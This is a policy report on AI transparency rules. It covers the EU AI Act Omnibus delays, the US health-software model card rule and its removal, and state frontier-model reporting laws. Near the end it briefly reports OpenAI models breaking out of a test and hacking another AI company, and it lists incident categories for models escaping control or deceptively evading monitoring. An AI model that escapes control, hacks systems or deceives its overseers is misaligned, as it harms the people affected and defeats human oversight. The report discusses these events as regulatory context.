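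- Deployers of Annex III systems tell people that such a system is helping to decide about them. Someone whom the decision seriously affects can ask for an explanation of the system's role.
- Providers of chatbots and similar systems make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI.
- Deployers label deepfakes for the people who see or hear them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
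- Providers of generative systems mark text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect (Article 50(2)).

Deployers also have to notify people whose emotions a system analyzes. For example, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and choose advertisements for them must put up a notice (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The sepsis alert would probably be high-risk as a medical device. From August 2028, its maker would have to give the hospital instructions, but the Act would probably not require anyone to notify the patient, because that duty covers only Annex III systems. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that the AI Act's requirements can be limited there. Medical device law could then replace some of what the Act requires the maker to tell the hospital.

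### From proposal to law in eight months

In July 2025, before the Commission proposed a delay, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. They said the rules were unclear and overlapped with other EU laws. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), member states were also worried because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

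The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on November 19, 2025, proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of those standards. It would also have ended registration for systems whose providers claim an exemption, and given existing generative systems six more months to start marking their output. The Commission expected the proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not prepare an impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for the start dates, since Parliament and the Council later considered several alternatives.

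Shortly before the proposal appeared, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions wrote to the Commission to oppose the wider digital package that the proposal was part of. They argued that the Commission was weakening people's rights in the name of simplification.

Data protection authorities took a position between the two. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective. But they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency.

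This suggestion was sensible because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her. An employer might still struggle to explain the software's role without proper documentation from the provider, and might not know whether the system was high-risk. Lawmakers could have separated the notice from the explanation, but they postponed the high-risk duties together.

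The Council settled its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted their report on March 18, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Talks between the Council and Parliament failed in April but succeeded on May 7. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported the next day that both institutions intended to finish before August 2. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The text was published on July 24 and took effect on July 27. If the talks had failed again, the duties on Annex III systems would have started that August without the standards.

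| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and instructions, Annex III systems | August 2, 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| Documentation and instructions, systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
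| Notice to people affected by Annex III systems | August 2, 2026 | Same as for Annex III documentation | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanations on request, and registration of high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | In practice, same as for Annex III documentation | In practice, December 2, 2027 |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | August 2, 2026 | Abolished | Kept with a shorter entry; in practice, December 2, 2027 |
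| Notice that one is dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
| Labels on deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking, systems launched from August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking, systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |

The words "in practice" are needed because of how the Omnibus was drafted. It postpones the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties on them. The articles on registration and explanations are in other parts, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. They seem to have no effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

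The Omnibus also reduced some paperwork permanently. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees, may file simplified technical documentation on a form the Commission will supply. The EDPB and EDPS had objected to easing safety duties according to a company's size, arguing that a company with few employees can sell software that affects very many people.

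### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, turn such requirements into technical steps. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that a company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, each company has to decide how much explanation is enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

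Many regulators were not ready either. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact for enforcement by August 2, 2025, but 高 reports that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, cites both delays and concludes that keeping the original date would have risked significantly increasing costs.

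The Commission proposed starting the compliance period only once it had confirmed that standards, guidelines or other support were available. Companies would not have had to comply before they could find out how. But they might have had only six months' notice of the deadline, and the Commission would have controlled the date. The EDPB and EDPS questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. Parliament and the Council both rejected it in favor of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text requires the Commission to have its support measures ready in time, citing legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays.

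Lawmakers made the dates predictable by fixing them at the latest ones the Commission's version would have allowed. Under that version, if the Commission had confirmed in early January 2027 that the standards were ready, the Annex III duties would have started that July, five months sooner than they now will.

In return, the Commission cannot move the dates by itself, so another postponement would need a new law. But Parliament and the Council have already passed one such law in about eight months, and the Omnibus has no provision for what happens if the standards are late again.

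### The register of exempt systems

The Act makes exceptions to Annex III, which would otherwise cover a good deal of harmless software. For example, a program that only sorts job applications into folders by department performs a narrow procedural task, so its provider can decide for itself that the program is not high-risk and avoid most of the duties. The 2024 Act still required the provider to register the system and say why it considered the system exempt.

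The Commission proposed to delete that requirement. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets the old and new wording side by side. The provider would still have had to document its assessment and give it to national authorities on request, but not register the system in the database. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. This assumes the provider has judged the risk correctly, and one purpose of the register is to let others check that judgment.

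The EDPB and EDPS objected that companies would have an incentive to claim the exemption without much thought. Authorities would not know which assessments to request, and customers would lose information they could use before buying a system. The saving was also tiny. The Commission's own figures showed that at most 1,485 companies would benefit, by €100 each:

1,485 × €100 = €148,500 a year

Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion. The final text calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it removes two items from the entry: a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry must still describe the system's purpose and identify the exemption. A journalist could therefore learn from the entry that a provider claims its hiring program performs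 a narrow procedural task, but not how the provider reached that conclusion or where the program is available.

Even the shorter entry reduces the problem of null compliance that Wright and colleagues found in New York City, because an EU provider that claims an exemption will have to say so publicly. A provider that ignores the Act will not appear in the register, but a regulator that finds one will have a clear violation to pursue.

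The requirement cost businesses little, so it was hard to present its removal as important relief for them. The data protection authorities also defended it before anyone had used it. They were well placed to do so because they are independent of the Commission and EU law required it to consult them. The federal investigators who used US company ownership reports had no such independence.

### Marking before and after December 2

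Parliament wanted existing generative systems to start marking their output by November 2, 2026, while the Council supported the Commission's date of February 2, 2027. They settled on December 2, 2026, in what Cuatrecasas describes as a last-minute agreement. Anyone who launched a system on or after August 2, 2026, had to mark its output from the start.

Standards were not ready for either the marking duty or the high-risk duties, so their absence does not explain why the former was delayed by four months and the latter by sixteen. On the day of the marking deadline, the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marks and detailed rules for detecting them across systems.

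The marking duty is easier to start without standards. It requires marks to be effective and reliable only as far as technically feasible, and it exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing. Providers could also follow a voluntary code of practice, which more than 180 organizations had signed by August. Some providers were already marking their output. OpenAI attached a record of origin to files and hid a signal called SynthID in the content itself, and it had extended both methods to audio. It planned to mark text as standards matured.

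Text is harder to mark because a user can copy the words without any attached record. A text watermark has to be a statistical pattern in word choice, which paraphrasing can weaken. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected some critics' claim that such patterns make AI writing worse, and that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its Claude models.

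Since December 2, a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for violating Article 50. The maximum for large companies is the higher of the two amounts, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for smaller companies it is the lower. A startup with €2 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €60,000.

Poland's AI enforcement office began work on October 28 and can inspect companies and impose fines. 凤凰网科技 calls it the first fully established national body of its kind in the EU. But it will not supervise the best-known chatbots, because the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. As of December 5, three days after the deadline, it was too early to tell how many providers had complied.

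### A job applicant's position until December 2027

A postponement can deprive people of disclosures even though the duties are still in the Act and nobody was receiving the disclosures before. For example, if a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants in October 2026, and an employer in Lisbon uses it to reject a man in November, he might not get disclosures that the original schedule would have required.

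Under the original timetable, the provider would have had to register the program and tell the employer about its accuracy and limitations. The employer would have had to tell the applicant that it was using the program and, if he asked, explain the program's role in his rejection. He now has no effective right to any of this under the AI Act. If the employer's website has a chatbot, however, he must be able to find out that it is an AI.

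He has other rights. EU data protection law entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions, although this may not help him if a recruiter looked at the ranking and made the final choice. Discrimination law also applies, but he would first need a reason to suspect the software.

His position might not improve when the duties start in December 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act set the cutoff for this exemption at August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems, and the Omnibus moved it to December 2, 2027. According to the final text, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the cutoff can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements. The October 2026 program would have missed the original cutoff but now qualifies for the exemption. If the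 program is unchanged in 2029, an applicant it rejects that year could still get no notice.

Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring such systems into compliance, a date the 2024 Act had already set. Private employers have no deadline. Vendors update software often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption eventually. But a vendor has good reason to describe each update as minor, and an applicant who does not know about the system cannot challenge that description.

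The delay is therefore effectively a rollback for people who apply for jobs during those sixteen months, because disclosures that start in December 2027 will not cover earlier decisions. It could also permanently narrow the Act by exempting systems launched in that period. The EDPB and EDPS warned in January 2026 that the later cutoff would exempt more systems, and they had opposed any exemption for existing systems since 2021.

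## Health software: the model card rule and its removal, 2023–2026

Since January 1, 2025, companies that sell certified health records software in the United States have had to give customers 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted this requirement in December 2023, proposed removing it in December 2025 and finalized the removal on October 26, 2026, effective December 28. Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, the requirement had applied to companies for almost a year when HHS proposed removing it, so people debating the removal had some experience to draw on.

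### How a voluntary program reaches most hospitals

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification program for electronic health record software. Private laboratories test each product against ONC's criteria, and separate bodies issue the certificates. Developers aren't legally required to apply, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software, so a developer without a certificate would lose most of its hospital customers. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

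Developers can skip some of the criteria, but decision support belongs to a basic set that hospitals need. In 2025, 183 developers had 232 products certified for it, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal to remove the duty. (ASTP/ONC was the office's name at the time.)

The program let HHS impose a disclosure duty on almost the whole industry without a new law from Congress. HHS could also remove the duty without one, because the statute behind the program lets the office choose the criteria.

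### What HTI-1 required

The 2023 rule is known as HTI-1, and ONC (2024) published the official text on January 9, 2024. The rule replaced an older criterion for decision support, which already required a few facts about each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them as a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release date. ONC calls such facts "source attributes".

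HTI-1 added a much longer list for predictive tools, meaning those that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. A sepsis score fitted to the records of past patients is predictive, but an alert that goes off whenever a patient's temperature passes a limit set by a medical guideline is not. The rule had no risk threshold, so it could cover a program that predicts missed appointments as well as one that predicts sepsis.

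The 31 source attributes fall into nine groups:

| Group | Items | What the developer had to state |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who made the tool, who paid for its development, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs a decision or replaces one |
| Cautions | 2 | Situations the tool does not suit, and its known risks and limitations |
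| Development | 4 | Which patients' records went into the training data, how well they represent the intended patients, and whether the tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from another source, where, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's own test data and on outside data, and any studies of the effect on patients |
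| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy and fairness after installation, and the results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and let users reach them from within the software, but did not have to publish them. HTI-1 also set no minimum accuracy and did not require external validation. A developer without external test results could say that the information was not available.

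The developer had to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplied. For a tool that a hospital had built or bought elsewhere, the software only had to provide a place to record the attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centers, says hospitals must supply all 31 items for tools they build themselves. This overstates the rule, which applied to developers that sought certification, not to their customers.

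Developers also had to analyze the risks of their predictive tools, including risks to accuracy, fairness, safety and privacy, and take steps to reduce them. They had to post a public summary of this work, which was the only required disclosure that a patient or journalist could easily read.

### What a card for Epic's sepsis model would have shown

By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had installed a sepsis alert from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software. Epic had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

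Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, their results work out as follows for every 1,000 stays:

- 66 patients developed sepsis.
- The score crossed the threshold for 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
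- The model missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.
- Of the 22 it caught, only about five had not already received timely antibiotics.

The last figure matters most to a hospital, since an alert is of little use if the patient's doctor has already started treatment.

Part of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and on when clinicians began treatment, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the test didn't account for the tuning hospitals do before switching on the alert.

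If HTI-1 had applied when a hospital was considering the alert in 2018, the performance section of the card would have given Epic's own figures. The external validation entry would have given results from other hospitals or stated that there were none. The description of the output should have explained what Epic counted as sepsis. The hospital could not have learned from the card that the AUC in Michigan would be 0.63. But if the card listed no outside test, the hospital could have run the model silently for a few months and compared its scores with patients' outcomes before letting it page any nurses.

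The episode also gives some support to people who doubt that a mandate is necessary. Outside researchers found the problem without one, and in 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. But hundreds of hospitals were using the alert by the time the study appeared, and few hospitals have researchers who can do such work. Epic's documentation was also incomplete before HTI-1. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared the documentation of twelve Epic models with published guidelines and found that it omitted many recommended items, especially on reliability and fairness.

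### From proposal to final rule

On April 16, 2025, the EHR Association, which represents developers of health records software, asked the office to drop the requirements, which had begun to apply three and a half months earlier. HHS announced its proposal, known as HTI-5, on December 22. It would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one on decision support.

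The proposal's reasoning was partly political. HTI-1 had cited Biden's Executive Order 14110. After revoking that order, Trump told agencies to review actions taken under it and, where appropriate, rescind those that conflicted with his own AI policy. ASTP/ONC admitted that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden signed the order, but noted that the aims were similar. The revocation gave the office a reason to reconsider the requirement but did not oblige the office to remove it.

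The public could comment until February 27, 2026. A large majority of the comments on the model card requirement opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the final rule. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), which opposed the removal, compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

The final rule was much more modest overall. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 alone. But it still removes the source attributes and the risk management duty. It deletes the provision that contained the whole list of attributes, including those that predated HTI-1, such as a tool's funding source. Hospitals are therefore entitled to less disclosure than they were before HTI-1.

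Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and three of its amendments on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review it sent to Congress in November. According to Nonalgorithmic, the model card requirement ends on the earlier date. By then, companies will have had to comply with it for just under two years.

### No evidence of benefit, after one year

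HTI-1 predicted that hospitals would use the disclosures to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In the 2025 proposal, ASTP/ONC said it had found no published research showing that the disclosures had improved hospitals' choices, and no public evidence that they had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that the expected benefits "are not being realized."

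That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Hospitals had been able to see the disclosures for less than a year, and medical research takes longer than that. The Michigan study was published in June 2021, about 20 months after its last patients left the hospital in October 2019. A similar study that started the day the duty began and took as long would have been published in the summer of 2027.

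The disclosure requirement also worked through hospital purchasing, which is slow. A hospital that had installed a sepsis alert in 2023 might not reconsider it until the contract came up for renewal. The disclosures could have influenced such a hospital only after the government had proposed abolishing them.

The lack of evidence doesn't show that the duty worked, either. HTI-1's $3 billion was a projection that assumed hospitals would read the disclosures, understand them and have a better tool to switch to. A hospital that runs Epic's records system can't easily switch to another company's alert. HHS could have postponed the decision and paid for a study, which would have given it a better basis for keeping or removing the duty.

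### Who reads a model card

ASTP/ONC also argued in the proposal that clinicians didn't use the disclosures. The EHR Association had told the office that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to read them during care. ASTP/ONC said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one.

The first claim is plausible, even though it comes from the companies that wanted the duty removed. A nurse paged by a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. has to check on the patient and won't stop to read about the training data. ONC had itself encouraged clinicians to use this information. In December 2024, its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

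The second claim is weaker, because hospitals rarely publish records of which screens their staff open. Developers might have been able to supply usage figures. For another criterion, on combining medication lists from different sources, the same proposal cites reports from three large developers, including a count of 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled. It gives no such count for source attributes. The office had also decided to stop requiring such reports for most functions from 2026, so it was collecting less of the kind of evidence it said was missing.

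Some commenters replied that clinicians had never been the main readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, they pointed to the hospital governance, procurement and safety teams that decide whether to buy a tool and when to switch it off. In HTI-1, regulators had also expected the information to help organizations decide whether to use a tool. A hospital team might read a card once before a purchase and again after an update, so a low view count would not show that the card was useless.

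Some evidence suggests that such readers existed. The guide for academic medical centers includes source attributes in its checklist for hospitals to complete before accepting a clinical AI tool, and claims that the requirement led several major centers to adopt model cards as their standard format. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, describes the attributes in *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* as a way for organizations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. These are recommendations and impressions, and they don't show how many committees read the cards or changed a decision because of them.

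A 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals gives a sense of how many were in a position to use the information. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

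These figures predate the duty, so they do not measure its effect, but they do suggest which hospitals had the most to gain from it. Nearly four in ten hospitals with predictive models had not checked the models' accuracy locally, and those that had were more likely to have high operating margins or to belong to a larger health system. For a small independent hospital, the developer's card may have been the only information about the tool's accuracy it was likely to see. But such a hospital is also the least likely to have a committee that would read the card, which weakens the argument that the duty protected it.

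### What the duty cost

HHS expects the final rule to save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of savings that continue forever, and Pennic gives the annual figure as $108.1 million, discounted at 7%:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = about $1.54 billion

HHS estimated in the proposal that removing the source attributes and the risk management duty would save between $6.8 million and $58.4 million a year. By the same method, that is worth between $97 million and $835 million, or 6% to 54% of the final rule's total. The share is also uncertain because HHS may have changed this estimate after the proposal. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) put the proposal's estimated total at $1.53 billion. The final rule's total is slightly higher even though the rule removes 20 fewer criteria, so HHS must have changed other estimates.

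Most of the range in the proposal's estimate comes from the time developers spend keeping the information up to date. The office estimated this at zero to 1,370 hours a year per product, depending partly on how many tools a developer supplies. Routine maintenance adds 211 to 442 hours. At the office's rate of $139 an hour, the total saving is $29,000 to $252,000 a year per product. Epic could easily afford that amount, but it could be a serious expense for a developer whose customers are a few dozen small clinics.

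The estimated benefits were still larger than the estimated costs, though nobody has measured either. Three billion dollars over ten years averages $300 million a year, so a fifth of the maximum sepsis savings would have covered even the duty's highest estimated cost.

The proposal's cost estimate also leaves out costs to hospitals. ASTP/ONC expected the removals to cost nothing apart from $284,132 for the time people would spend reading the new rule. But a hospital that still wants to know how its sepsis alert was tested will have to pay staff or lawyers to get the answer from the developer, and many hospitals may ask the same developer the same questions. The office assumed developers would invest their savings in new technology, which might benefit hospitals later, rather than pass them on directly in lower prices.

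The office could have made the duty cheaper to meet by shortening the list of 31 attributes, for example by keeping only those on intended use, external validation and performance. The same proposal similarly narrowed another part of the decision support criterion, which had required software to support predictive tools that use any item in a national list of standard health data. Developers had complained that this included items such as the type of a patient's phone number, which hardly any medical tool would need.

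### Overlap with other federal rules

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final rule also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The FDA and the discrimination rule don't already produce the information that model cards required, though the model card duty would have been wasteful if they did.

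The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Many tools inside health records systems therefore never go through FDA review. A doctor would find it hard to review that basis without information about how the tool works, so HTI-1's disclosures supported the exclusion instead of duplicating the FDA's work.

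The rule against discrimination covers more tools, but it puts the duty on hospitals and other providers. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital often can't tell what a tool uses unless the developer discloses it. The office's December 2024 guidance presented the new disclosures as a way to help providers comply with the discrimination rule. Once the disclosures end, hospitals will have less information for meeting the same obligation.

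The EHR Association had a better argument about fairness between companies. HTI-1 covered developers of certified records software but not the many other companies that sell AI to hospitals, which the association called "simply unacceptable". A startup could sell a sepsis alert without providing any source attributes, while Epic had to provide all 31. The office had no power to extend the duty to the startup, so it could treat them equally only by removing the duty for Epic too. But removing it greatly reduces transparency, because most hospitals with predictive models get at least some of them from their records supplier.

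### Why the office spared other requirements

*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the office significantly scaled back its original plan. The office kept basic requirements for privacy, security, usability and quality management, and allowed more time for an older format hospitals use to exchange summaries of patients' care.

Developers defended some of the requirements that survived. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule because it included changes the association had recommended and left out proposals the office had dropped after the association raised concerns. The association was also pleased that the office had postponed changes to the information-blocking rules, which stop companies and providers from obstructing access to patients' records. It did not name the criteria it had defended, but its support for the final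 rule shows that companies sometimes want a requirement to stay, as some food manufacturers did with federal nutrition labels. Developers had already built their products around the older criteria, and a common format for exchanging records is useful to a company only if its competitors use it too.

Cost explains some of the choices. The proposal would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, but the office estimated that this would save only about $4 million to $8 million a year in total. Dropping security requirements for medical records would have been hard to defend for so little money. Yet the office also kept basic usability requirements, although it had expected to save $22 million to $33 million a year by removing the main one, which makes developers test their software with real users. That saving is close to the middle of the range it estimated for removing the model card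 duty.

In its proposal, the office cited both wide and limited use of a function as reasons to remove requirements. It wanted to remove the criterion on combining medication lists because nearly all the large developers supported the function and would probably continue to do so without the requirement. It wanted to remove a criterion on marking sensitive records because only 35 of 707 certified products had adopted it. The first argument resembles the SEC's claim that companies already supply climate information voluntarily.

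Some of the companies that paid for the model card requirement opposed it. The requirement was also connected to an executive order that the president had revoked, and it had only a year of experience behind it. Many commenters supported it, but most hospitals did not yet rely on the cards, and the office could disagree with commenters as long as it gave reasons. The office had addressed its earlier finding on benefits, as administrative law requires, although a court might ask whether a few months without published studies was enough to reject that finding.

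### What hospitals can do after December 28

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring a new set whenever the developer updates a model. Developers have already prepared descriptions of their existing tools, so giving those descriptions to a customer should take little work at first. Getting descriptions of new tools and keeping the old ones accurate will be harder, because both require the continuing work that developers wanted to avoid.

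A large health system can probably insist on such a clause, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have to accept the developer's standard contract. The rural hospital could still benefit if larger customers persuade the developer to keep one model card for all customers, or if the developer also sells in Europe, where the AI Act will require similar instructions for medical device software from August 2028. Otherwise, it would have to test the sepsis alert on its own patients, and it may have too few cases in a year to tell a good model from a poor one.

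## Reporting laws for frontier models, 2024–2026

In September 2025, California became the first US state to require developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents. That law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the EU has had its own rules for the same companies since August 2025. None of these laws has been repealed. But New York scaled back its law shortly after adopting it, and all three states define a reportable incident narrowly. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked another AI company, California said that SB 53 did not require a report.

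### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more ambitious SB 1047. The earlier bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the attorney general and keep the ability to shut down their models. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. In an unusual step, eight California members of Congress intervened in the state debate, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

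Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and asked for an evidence-based approach.

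He then convened a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers would design and disclose their own precautions and others would check the results. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill, to carry out the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the expanded bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*).

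SB 53 dropped SB 1047's special liability for harm, shutdown requirement, audits, duties on computing companies, state board, and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It kept the disclosure duties in a different form. Developers must publish a framework, similar to the safety protocol SB 1047 would have required, and report incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours. SB 53 also kept whistleblower protection and added two disclosures, a report with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

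Newsom signed this version even though it, too, covers only models trained with very large amounts of computation, so his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive. The missing duties and the political cover from his own experts' report better explain his change of mind. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of the safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

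### What the three state laws require

The table is based on the statutes' texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
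| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Large developers, who must follow it and review it yearly | Same, but the framework must describe their methods "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers: intended uses, restrictions, languages, contact route. Large ones add summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' part in them | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
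| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary, every three months by default | Same | Same |
| Reportable incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four |
| Deadline and recipient | 15 days after discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the same point, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
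| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | Same as California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
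| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audits |

The incident definition matters most, because it determines whether the state hears anything at all. All three laws use the same four categories:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
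- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers bodily injury
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

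These categories leave out events that most people would expect a safety regulator to hear about. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result, and by then the weights could have been in use for months. Only the deception category allows a report before any harm occurs.

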